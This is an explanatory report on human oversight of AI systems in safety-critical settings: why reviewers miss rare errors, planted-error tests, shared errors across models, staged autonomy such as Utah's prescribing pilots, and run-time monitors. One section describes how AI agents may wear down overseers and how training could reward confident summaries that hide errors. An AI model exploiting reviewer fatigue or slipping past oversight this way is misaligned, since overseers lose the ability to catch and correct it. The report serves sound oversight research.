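Evidence from one company seems more reassuring at first. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers whose employer had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes per developer doubled, and the share that developers later reverted (undid) did not rise.

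This suggests that AI did not cause many obvious mistakes, but reverts are a weak measure of rare faults. Developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem, and even then they may fix the problem with a new change instead. A fault that appears only when a sensor fails on a cold morning could stay in a car for years.

Even if developers eventually reverted every change with a rare, dangerous fault, the share of changes reverted would barely rise as these faults became more common. Suppose developers revert 1% of changes for ordinary reasons, and one change in 10,000 has a rare, dangerous fault. If AI tripled the rate of dangerous faults, the share of reverted changes would rise by only 0.02 percentage points. In a sample of 100,000 changes, chance alone typically moves that share by about 0.03 points. If the number of changes also doubled, the company would have six times as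 many dangerous faults as before, or twice as many if the fault rate stayed the same.

### One update, many cars

Manufacturers can now install firmware over the internet, so a fault can reach cars that people are already driving. In October 2025, Jeep sent an update to some Wrangler 4xe hybrids. Ars Technica's *Software update bricks some Jeep 4xe hybrids over the weekend* reported that cars lost power after the update, and some owners said this happened at motorway speed. Jeep withdrew the update. There is no public evidence that AI wrote the code or played any part in the failure.

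The update caused a common-mode failure like CrowdStrike's, but in moving vehicles. Drivers could do little because the cars seemed to work normally until they lost power.

Manufacturers can limit such a failure by sending an update to a few cars first. Suppose 100,000 cars each make three trips a day, and a new fault cuts the power on one trip in 50. If every car gets the update at once, about 6,000 lose power on the first day. If only 1,000 cars get it, about 60 lose power, and the company can stop the release. But if the fault occurs on one trip in a million, the first 1,000 cars will probably run for most of a year without a failure. After the full release, the fleet would have a failure about every three days.

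### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO 26262 mainly concerns malfunctions. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, such as a camera blinded by glare. In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which extends both approaches to AI components in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard and revise later.

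Engineers following the specification turn the car's safety goals into specific requirements for the AI component and treat training and test data as part of the design. For a system like Uber's, they might require the software to detect people crossing away from crosswalks at night, including people pushing bicycles. They would then have to show that the data contain enough such cases, test the model on separate examples, and analyse how its remaining errors could cause harm. The specification also calls for a reasoned argument that the AI is safe enough, and for monitoring after the car goes on sale so that engineers can respond when road conditions differ from those in the data.

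This addresses some of the reasons AI fails in rare conditions, but engineers can collect data only for conditions they have thought of. Ranjbar and colleagues also point out that large models may respond too slowly for a car's deadlines and that engineers often cannot explain a model's decisions well enough to justify them.

ISO/PAS 8800 offers little help to engineers who accept AI-written firmware, because its guidance on tools covers those used to build AI models for the car. If a chatbot writes conventional code for a brake controller, the finished car may contain no AI, and the engineer has to rely on ISO 26262's rules on tools, which were not written with language models in mind. The 2026 draft from ISO and IEC, which has an annex on AI-based software tools, may eventually fill that gap.

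## What helps people catch rare machine errors

A standard can require engineers to review AI-written firmware, but an engineer who only skims the code can comply and still miss a fault. Employers can make such reviews more effective in several ways, but researchers have tested most of these on letter searches, medical images or written cases, where errors are far more common than in a mature safety-critical system.

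### Planted errors

Organisations can plant fake errors so that people encounter errors more often. Many airports do this with threat image projection, in which software adds a stored x-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners who report the weapon learn at once that it was a fake. Under EU rules, screeners who catch too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

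At one European airport, screeners caught 88% of the planted images. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of the images, they judged about a third unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, a gun lay on top of a small purse, an unlikely place for a terrorist to hide it. Screeners may learn to spot the bad editing instead of the weapon, so they might catch fewer than 88% of real weapons.

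Planted targets can also help people find real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search 250 displays of Ls for a letter T, which appeared in 10% of them. Students found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in another 50 displays that always had a T and pointed it out after each answer, and false alarms stayed rare.

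However, the benefit was limited to targets like the planted ones. In another experiment, students searched for Ts and Os. When every planted target was a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people looked first at shapes resembling the target that the researchers planted most often. The match need not be exact, since planted guns and knives in an earlier experiment helped people find other guns and knives. But an engineer who keeps finding planted timing errors in brake firmware may still overlook a requirement that the AI misread.

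Planted errors can also make people report more faults without making them better at recognising them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested this with simulated mammograms. In one arrangement, two people read each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person read each image but also saw many planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Readers had the same workload in both arrangements. In the more realistic of two experiments, planted targets seemed to increase detection, but false alarms almost tripled. In signal detection terms, people had lowered their criterion for reporting a target without becoming more sensitive.

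The participants were mostly students, so radiologists might do better. But the two studies also differ in how easy the targets were to recognise. A T is obvious once someone looks straight at it, while a simulated tumour can look much like the background. Planted errors should therefore work best for mistakes that a reviewer would recognise if they looked properly, such as a drug dose ten times too high. Extra false alarms also matter less when checking doses, because a second check takes a minute, whereas a false alarm in breast screening means more tests for a healthy woman.

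Planted errors let an employer measure how well reviewers detect errors, even if they don't improve detection. Suppose an AI makes one error in 10,000 outputs and a reviewer checks 200 outputs a day. The reviewer sees a real error about once every 50 working days, which is too rare to measure how often they miss one. If the employer plants an error in one output in 100, the reviewer sees two a day, or 250 in six months. A reviewer who misses 25 of them has a miss rate of 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 14%. This estimate applies only to errors like the planted ones. The employer must also withdraw every planted error that a reviewer approves before it reaches a patient or a machine.

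### Judging without seeing the AI's answer

People cannot copy an AI's mistake if they have not seen its answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. Their answer stands if they agree, and otherwise a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

The researchers did not run a live trial. They took ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting fake videos, and calculated what the procedure would have produced. It was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average. But the result depended on whether the AI was right:

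| | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of separate judgement compared with advice | +10.4 points | −11.9 points |
| Tie-breakers who chose the right answer | 71% | 47% |
| People who disagreed with the AI's advice and ended with the right answer | 34% | 80% |

People who had already answered seldom changed their minds after receiving the AI's advice, so they kept wrong answers that it could have corrected but were also protected from its errors. A tie-breaker, who steps in when the first person and the AI disagree, has no earlier answer to defend. But the cases that the AI got wrong were often hard for people too, so tie-breakers frequently made the same mistake. And if the first person shares the AI's error, nobody else looks at the case.

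Separate judgement did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. It gained about 8 points in cases where the AI was right and lost about 2.7 in cases where the AI was wrong, weighted by how often each occurred. Showing people the advice would have been the better choice if a mistake made when the AI was wrong did more than about three times as much harm as one made when the AI was right.

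Suppose the same differences held for an AI that is wrong once in 1,000 cases. In a million cases, separate judgement would produce about 104,000 more right answers where the AI was right, and about 119 fewer where it was wrong. That might be an excellent trade in cancer screening, because many of the 104,000 could be tumours that a person would have missed. It might be a bad one in grid control, where the 104,000 might be slightly cheaper ways to relieve congestion and one of the 119 additional wrong answers might cause a blackout.

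The differences would probably change, though. In at least two of the datasets, people answered before they saw the AI's answer, which makes it easier to stick to their own. The inexperienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment saw a suggestion straight away, and seldom gave the right answer when the suggestion was wrong. Where people defer that much, separate judgement could be better even in cases the AI gets wrong.

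The procedure also takes more work. Depending on the dataset, between 22% and 49% of cases needed a second person, and the first person had to do the whole task without help, though this keeps people in practice. Berger and colleagues suggest using the most skilled staff as tie-breakers, because they see only the disputed cases. Where a missed fault is much worse than a false alarm, an organisation could instead investigate whenever either the person or the AI reports a problem. An AI's omission would then cause harm only if the person missed the problem too.

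### Warnings about single answers

A reliable sign of which answers are doubtful could help a reviewer with limited time decide which to check more closely. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a sign on 72 physicians with training in AI. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice, which had serious errors planted in it for three of the cases. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic-light signal for each case.

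According to Lahore University of Management Sciences' registration of the trial, three models (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each rated their confidence in the advice, and the average determined the traffic light. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green at 100%. GPT-5.1 had also produced the advice, so it was rating its own output.

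Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is promising for a cheap measure, but the score combines cases with right and wrong advice, so it does not show how many more errors the physicians caught. The trial also cannot separate the effects of the traffic light and the accuracy figure. The researchers had inserted the errors, so the raters were looking for mistakes that none of them had made, and they might be worse at spotting an error that GPT-5.1 made by itself.

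If a light turns green when several models agree, it will also turn green on a wrong answer when the models share an error. Suppose physicians catch half of an AI's errors without the lights. Suppose that with the lights, they catch 90% of the errors marked red but stop checking answers marked green. If the lights mark 80% of the errors red, physicians catch 72% of all errors. If the lights mark only 40% red, physicians catch 36%, which is fewer than they would have caught without the lights.

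*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) examines how often two models accept the same false claim. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, both accept 0.5% of them when their errors are independent, but 5% when their errors overlap completely. In tests of 15 models, up to 37% of the claims accepted by both models in a pair were false.

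Choosing models from different families helped only a little, and mattered less than how accurate each model was. In one set of tests, which used the models' internal activity instead of their written answers, it cut the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the activity, that share rose slightly.

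Other results on combining models are mixed. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), by contrast, groups of models selected for diversity gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction was 4.3 wrong answers per 100 questions, on a benchmark where the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered. This is a good tradeoff for a warning system, because a person can handle the unanswered cases.

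Developers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong about one. But the check misses the error if a model consistently answers that 61 is larger, because its answers don't contradict each other.

### When more reviewers make misses worse

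Adding human reviewers can also backfire. In the blood-cell experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, majority votes missed more of the rare cancerous cells than individual students did. If each of three independent reviewers misses a fault with probability *m*, the majority misses it with probability

3*m*² − 2*m*³

When each reviewer misses 30% of faults, a majority vote misses 22% with three reviewers and 13% with seven. When each misses 60%, the vote misses 65% with three and 71% with seven. Under a majority rule, adding reviewers therefore helps only if each is more likely than not to catch the fault, and the prevalence effect can push people below that level. If one report out of three were enough to trigger an investigation, reviewers who each miss 60% of faults would together miss only 22%, though they would raise more false alarms.

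Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app whose users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Of the images that needed labels, 20% showed cancerous cells. The researchers mixed in images with known answers and told users after each one whether they had been right. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of these feedback images for some users and in 50% for others. Users in the 50% group missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms.

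Asking people for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers also helped. When 20% of the feedback images were cancerous, groups of nine who answered yes or no missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Groups who gave probabilities missed fewer. After the researchers corrected those probabilities, the groups missed about 9%, with false alarms on about 3% of normal cells.

The correction worked because the groups underestimated the chance of cancer in a predictable way. In one example, when a group's average estimate was between 29% and 43%, about 75% of the cells were cancerous. The researchers measured this gap on the images with known answers and raised the other estimates to match. They had to correct the group averages because the groups still missed about 55% when only each person's answers were corrected.

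When several engineers review an AI's output, safety teams could use the same method by asking each engineer for the probability of a fault. But they would need many examples with known answers, and an AI that fails once in 10,000 outputs supplies very few. The method is also untested at such low rates, since in this experiment one image in five was cancerous.

### Explanations and forced reflection

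The evidence that explanations help people judge an AI's advice is weak, although developers often add them for this purpose. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Other research found that explanations can make people accept wrong advice more often. In the data Berger and colleagues used on expert dermatologists, advice with explanations was no better than advice alone.

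This fits the earlier calculation of when checking is worthwhile, because a useful explanation reduces the time and effort a check takes. If an AI recommends a dose and shows the line in the patient's record that lists their weight, a nurse can verify the calculation in seconds. A paragraph of plausible reasoning about why the dose is suitable takes longer to read and contains little that the nurse can verify.

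Forced reflection makes people think before they can accept the AI's answer, for example by having them record their own answer first or give a reason why the AI could be wrong. *AI Watchdog* describes this as more reliable than explanations at reducing automation bias in single decisions, but cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric risk assessment in which three versions of forced reflection failed, particularly among people who do not enjoy demanding thought. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

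Staff who find a safeguard annoying will look for ways around it, as some Claude Code users did when they switched off permission prompts. When a safeguard requires a written reason, people may paste in the same phrase every time. It therefore makes sense to reserve forced reflection for a few irreversible decisions. Slowing people down is not enough by itself. Becker and colleagues cite studies in which the prevalence effect persisted despite either a compulsory delay or live feedback showing which parts of a display people had not yet looked at.

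### Accountability, training and practice

Stein reports that personal accountability seems to reduce automation errors, but being watched may not help people detect rare targets in particular. In a study that Becker and colleagues cite, filming people while they searched improved their overall detection but did not reduce the prevalence effect. Accountability also requires someone to review the record, and Uber rarely reviewed its video of test operators. Holding people responsible for errors they could not have detected would mainly encourage them to reject good advice.

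General training in AI did not fully protect the physicians in the first trial by Qazi and colleagues. There is more reason to expect training on real failures to help, because most users of a reliable AI have never seen it fail. Recorded failures could show them what an error looks like and correct their sense of how likely errors are. The effect may fade quickly, however. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites research in which a burst of frequent targets influenced people for only a few dozen further searches. If training on failures wears off similarly, a few examples every week would work better than a yearly course.

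Regular manual practice addresses a different problem, the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. The evidence for it comes partly from the Polish colonoscopy study, which did not test whether practice would have prevented the decline it found. Practising on real patients also lowers the detection rate. If AI raises that rate by 9 percentage points, doing one examination in ten without AI lowers the average by 0.9 points. Doctors could avoid this by practising on recorded examinations, but they would not get practice handling the camera.

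### How AI agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem is worse with current AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who supervises an agent has to follow its plan, judge each action and foresee the consequences, all while doing their own work. The agent produces material faster than anyone can read it, so people resort to shortcuts, such as assuming code is right because it passed its tests. Their own skills also fade from lack of use.

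Mitchell and colleagues add that this decline could feed back into the AI, because developers often train models on people's reactions. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training may reward confident summaries and simplified plans, which make the next error harder to notice.

This is a position paper, and its feedback loop is a hypothesis. Evidence from other fields, including the research on vigilance and the colonoscopy study, supports parts of the argument, but much of the evidence on agents comes from users' own accounts. The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It replies that people evaluate a search engine's results but authorise an agent's actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. That reply is plausible for someone approving hundreds of actions a day, but less convincing for someone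 reviewing one finished piece of work, which is closer to evaluating a search result.

Many of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose are described above, including planted errors, recording a view before seeing the AI's, and regular work without AI. They also suggest enforced breaks, rotating staff between tasks, and ending productivity targets that reward quick approval. They do not test these proposals, but they recommend combining several because no single one is likely to be enough.

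Another proposal is to monitor how long reviewers take and how often they disagree with the AI. Its proponents acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that staff may start gaming the measure, for instance by leaving a page open longer before approving it. The figures are also ambiguous. If reviewers reject fewer of an agent's plans each month, the agent may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped reading. An employer can find out which by planting errors in some plans and counting how many the reviewers catch.

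## Loosening human oversight in stages

Since no remedy keeps reviewers reliably alert, organisations also have to decide how much an AI may do without them. Under staged oversight, an organisation loosens human checks step by step, only when evidence it specified in advance supports doing so, and tightens them again when the AI or its reviewers fail.

### One system in five stages

Suppose a grid operator wants an AI to control voltage by switching shunt reactors, a task Spanish operators did by hand in 2025. The AI makes 100 decisions a day. The thresholds below are invented, but a real plan would need thresholds just as specific.

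| Stage | Who decides | Evidence needed to move on | What sends the AI back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Operators, without seeing the AI's choices | 3,000 choices in a row that a simulator rates as safe | An unsafe choice restarts the count |
| Advice | Operators, after seeing the AI's suggestion | Operators reject at least 90% of planted bad suggestions | Operators reject fewer than 80% |
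| Approval of each action | The AI proposes an action, and an operator allows or blocks it | 3,000 more safe proposals, with operators still blocking 90% of planted errors | An operator approves an unsafe action |
| Review afterwards | The AI acts, and operators examine every action that day | 10,000 actions without a serious error | A serious error, or voltage outside its limits |
| Sampled review | The AI acts, and operators examine 5% of actions at random and all unusual ones | None, as this is the last stage | A serious error, a software update or a major change to the grid |

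In shadow mode the AI runs on live data, but its output affects nothing. This is the only stage at which operators make their decisions independently of the AI, so disagreements between them are especially informative. The stage lasts 30 days and covers 3,000 of the AI's choices. If none of them is unsafe, then by the rule of three the rate of unsafe choices is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence.

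Testers cannot see in shadow mode what would happen if the AI acted. If the AI would have left a reactor off at noon but the operators connected it, every later reading reflects the operators' choice. Because the AI's mistakes never affect the system, testers may overlook small errors that would compound. A month of testing in spring also leaves the AI's response to winter storms untested.

Approval fatigue is more likely when operators approve an AI system's actions than when they receive its advice. Approving an action only takes the press of a button, but an operator who receives advice still has to choose an action and carry it out.

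Reviewing an AI's actions afterwards is suitable only if people can undo them. Operators can disconnect a reactor, but they cannot undo a blackout, so any action that could cause one should stay subject to approval or a hard limit, however good the AI's record is. Returning the AI to an earlier stage works only if operators can still do the job, so they need regular manual practice even in the last stage.

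### Autonomy and reach

An organisation can increase an AI's reach in stages, as well as its autonomy. Autonomy is how much the AI may do without a person, and reach is how many machines, sites or patients it affects. The table shows how often a dangerous decision would get through if the AI made 100 decisions a day at each site, one in 10,000 were dangerous, and operators blocked 80% of the dangerous ones.

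| | 10 sites | 100 sites |
|---|---|---|
| An operator approves each action | Every 50 days | Every 5 days |
| The AI acts alone | Every 10 days | Every day |

A company that removed human approval and expanded to 100 sites in the same week would let through 50 times as many dangerous actions. It would also find it harder to tell which change caused a problem. For both reasons, it should make one change at a time.

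Running an AI system at only a few sites at first limits the damage from a fault that would hit every copy at once, as in the CrowdStrike outage, even if every reviewer misses it. But a trial at a few sites cannot show how a large number of copies will behave together, such as whether a hundred voltage controllers would together push the voltage too low.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah lets companies test AI under temporary exemptions from state rules. In October 2026, it approved an AI from Nolla Health that issues first-time acne prescriptions (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

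*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a pilot that loosens physician oversight in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review a sample every week.

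If the first 100 cases contained no serious errors, the rule of three would put the error rate below about 3%. With 500 such cases, it would be below about 0.6%. To show that the rate was below one in 100,000, Nolla would need about 300,000 cases without a serious error. The next table shows the chance of finding a problem with each number of patients, assuming physicians recognise every serious error.

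| True rate of serious errors | Chance of seeing one in 100 patients | Chance of seeing one in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99.4% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The early stages can therefore detect a badly flawed system, but will almost certainly miss a very rare failure. Reviewing only a sample of the AI's decisions finds such failures even more slowly. If physicians review 10% of prescriptions and one in 100,000 has a serious error, the AI will issue a million prescriptions, on average, before the first such error appears in a sample.

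The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a stricter account of the safeguards in some ways. In the first stage, two physicians must independently approve each prescription. To advance, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time across hundreds of cases, and must not miss any "hard stop", a rule that makes it refuse a case or refer it to a person. A severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure returns the service to full physician review.

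An agreement rate depends on the reviewers as well as the AI. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and physicians notice half of its errors, they will agree with it 95% of the time, enough to meet a 95% threshold. Utah set higher thresholds for Legion Health, whose AI renews some psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, the AI's agreement rate with physicians must exceed 98% for its first 250 decisions and 99% for the next 1,000. But if physicians approved everything without reading it, agreement would be 100%. The state would get a better measure by planting errors or by having physicians decide before they see the AI's answer.

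The return to full review also depends on somebody noticing harm and connecting it to the AI. Full review would probably return after a severe allergic reaction on the first day, but it might not if a patient had a stroke months after the AI renewed a blood-pressure drug that no longer suited them.

### What Doctronic's results show

Utah's longest-running prescribing pilot, which began in January 2026, uses an AI from Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) required physicians to check renewals for the first 250 patients in advance and the next 1,000 afterwards, then 5–10% of renewals each month. The first 250 patients would have averaged little more than one case per drug. The state later required 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs before that group could move to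 the next stage. If all 250 were free of serious errors, the error rate for the group would be below about 1.2%. An uncommon drug in the group might still have only a few cases.

In the first five months of Doctronic's Utah pilot, physicians agreed with 91% of the prescription renewals the AI recommended. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that a second physician reviewed the rest, and that at least one of the two judged the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Some of the first physicians' objections were only requests for more information, so the 97% may fairly reflect ordinary disagreement between doctors.

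Counting a renewal as a problem only if both physicians object is a poor way to measure safety. If each physician independently recognises 70% of unsafe renewals, both will object to only 49% of them, and this method will count the other 51% as appropriate.

After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Later data gave more reason for caution. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), citing an investigation published by the broadcaster KUER, reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. Physicians flagged 13 of the renewals they reviewed for safety concerns, with both reviewers disagreeing with the AI. Human review was therefore still finding possible errors, though the error rate can't be calculated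 without the number of renewals reviewed.

Loosening oversight in stages also requires someone with the knowledge and authority to stop the process. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw Doctronic's programme. Members of Utah's medical licensing board learned about the programme from the news. In April, 11 of the licensing board's 14 members signed a letter recommending its immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state kept the programme running but set up a joint working group with the licensing board. The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

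### Limiting the harm instead of the error rate

Nolla's short list of treatments protects patients from rare errors that the review stages would miss. The AI can prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients apply to the skin, such as azelaic acid. It cannot prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. It must also refuse or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne. If 0.6% of its prescriptions were wrong, most of the harm would probably be irritated skin or acne that did not improve.

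The review stages help to estimate *p*, the AI's error rate, in the earlier formula for expected harm, *N* × *p* × *m* × *h*. The short list reduces *h*, the harm per missed error. It works from the first prescription and does not depend on anyone noticing a mistake.

But a rule that excludes certain patients works only if the AI has the right information. A patient may not know she is pregnant, for example. Some drugs on Doctronic's list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require blood tests for safe use. Researchers quoted by Nonalgorithmic found no public evidence that the system has access to the results, and wrote that rules cannot escalate a case based on data the system doesn't have.

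Doctronic also hopes to add injectable drugs to the list once the system has proved safe. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health-law scholar Michelle Mello considers most of the drugs in Doctronic's pilot low-risk but warns that approval of one use can quickly lead to a much larger role for AI. Each new type of drug should start again at the first stage, because 500 good acne prescriptions are no evidence that the system can prescribe insulin safely. Utah has also removed drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can cause dangerous ones.

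### Run-time monitors

A hard limit can also be built into a machine. A run-time monitor, such as the Safety Cage on the InnoCube satellite, is a simple, separately checked program that overrides a complex program when the complex one exceeds safe limits. Engineers may be able to test a monitor thoroughly because it has only a few rules.

Suppose an AI flies a drone that must not cross a fence. The drone travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs

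20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres

to stop. If the monitor takes half a second to respond, the drone covers another 10 metres. Its position may also be wrong by 5 metres. The monitor must therefore take control while the drone still appears to be at least 55 metres from the fence. It does not have to know why the AI is flying towards the fence, and it works just as well after ten years without a failure.

A monitor needs reliable measurements, a safe action to take and a limit that engineers can define. A drone can often stop and hover, but a program that reads scans has no equivalent safe action. Its monitor would also have to find a tumour to detect that the program had missed it.

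The monitor should also have its own sensors if possible. Suppose an AI gives a dangerous command once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of these commands, regardless of what caused them. A dangerous command then gets through once in 10 million hours. Now suppose 1% of the dangerous commands come from a faulty sensor that the monitor also uses, and the monitor misses all of these. A dangerous command then gets through about once in 900,000 hours, roughly 11 times as often.

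False alarms are another risk, because they can lead engineers to weaken a safeguard or switch it off. Uber delayed its test car's emergency braking for this reason. A monitor that intervenes as late as it safely can will cause fewer false alarms, but leaves less room for measurement error.

### Three sets of rules

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. This requirement was due to take effect in August 2026. EU lawmakers have agreed to postpone it to December 2, 2027 for a list of high-risk uses, including AI safety components in electricity supply, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars or aircraft, which have their own EU safety laws.

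Under the FDA's predetermined change control plans, a medical device maker describes the software changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks each might create. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release those changes without a new application. A plan might allow a retrained model to replace the old one if it finds at least 95% of the tumours in 2,000 new scans that all contain one. This test would block a clearly worse model, but a type of tumour that makes up one case in 1,000 would appear in only about two of the scans.

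EASA sorts aviation AI into three levels by how much authority the system has. At Level 1, the person makes the decisions. At Level 2, the AI may carry out some of them under supervision. At Level 3, the AI decides and acts, and a person intervenes only in certain circumstances or not at all. Developers need stronger evidence for higher levels. The level depends on the system's design, so a good record in service does not by itself move a system to a higher level.

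None of the three schemes sets a minimum share of errors that a human supervisor must catch. A company could therefore meet Article 14 by providing a stop button and training, even if its operator misses most failures. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It also recommends adding people who look for patterns across many decisions, since a person approving single outputs may not notice a gradual decline.

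### Does early success teach complacency?

Staged oversight can encourage the inattention it is meant to guard against. Reviewers who see hundreds of good decisions come to expect them, and the same reviewers then certify that the AI is ready for the next stage.

Organisations can reduce this problem by making each step depend on the reviewers' performance too, as in the voltage example. They can also give reviewers fewer cases and more time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. Reviewers may learn more about common errors by reading a sample carefully than by looking quickly at everything, although they will miss most individual errors.

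If reviewers have already become inattentive, ending the approval stage removes little protection. The greater danger is that managers believe the reviewers are still catching errors and therefore see no need for a monitor or a hard limit.

### Who gets the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for the failure of an automated system they barely controlled, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly at fault, but Uber's design and staffing decisions also contributed to the crash.

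Utah's pilot programmes could create a similar problem, because every prescription goes out under a physician's licence, including those the AI issues by itself. A physician who reviews 10% of prescriptions would still have the other 90% issued under their licence.

One way to avoid this is to hold people responsible only for what they can control. Faas and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight: the person must have the power to intervene, enough information to know when to intervene, control over their own actions (which exhaustion, for example, can reduce) and the right motivation. A physician who never saw a prescription had neither the information nor a chance to intervene, so the company should be held responsible for it.

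Utah has partly adopted this principle. Companies must have malpractice insurance or insure themselves, patients keep their right to sue, and the state says companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. But researchers cited by Nonalgorithmic report that Doctronic's terms limit damages and require patients to use individual arbitration, which could make those rights hard to use.

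### When people make a good system worse

A human check can also introduce errors. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination tended to beat both, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to reduce performance. The later lung pathology trial fits this pattern, since the AI alone was more accurate than the pathologists who used it.

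Suppose an AI is wrong once in 1,000 cases. A reviewer corrects half of its errors but wrongly overrules 0.2% of its right answers. In 10,000 cases, the reviewer fixes 5 of the AI's 10 errors and creates about 20 new ones, so the total rises from 10 to about 25. The reviewer is still worth having if an uncorrected AI error is more than about four times as harmful as a wrong override. That could easily be true in a safety-critical system.

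An organisation can keep much of the benefit by letting reviewers pause an action and ask for a second opinion, but not replace the AI's answer with their own. This works only where a pause is safe, such as when a grid operator can wait a few minutes for a congestion plan. It would not work for an aircraft that is landing.

### The case for removing the supervisor

Some systems may be safer with no human supervisor than with an inattentive one. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, although nobody sits behind the wheel to take over. Without a supervisor, engineers have to design a system that can reach a safe state by itself. Uber, by contrast, had an operator in the car and switched off Volvo's automatic braking.

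Existing human checks can also be weaker than they sound. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that clinicians often approve prescription renewals from a queue, with limited review of each patient's recent tests. An AI that asks every patient about side effects and other medicines might be an improvement, even if nobody checks its decisions.

The case for loosening oversight in stages is strongest where failures happen often enough to measure and each one harms few people, because a company can then show that the system does better alone. Waymo has shown this for injury crashes but not yet for deaths. No company could show it for an AI that might black out a region once in 50 years.

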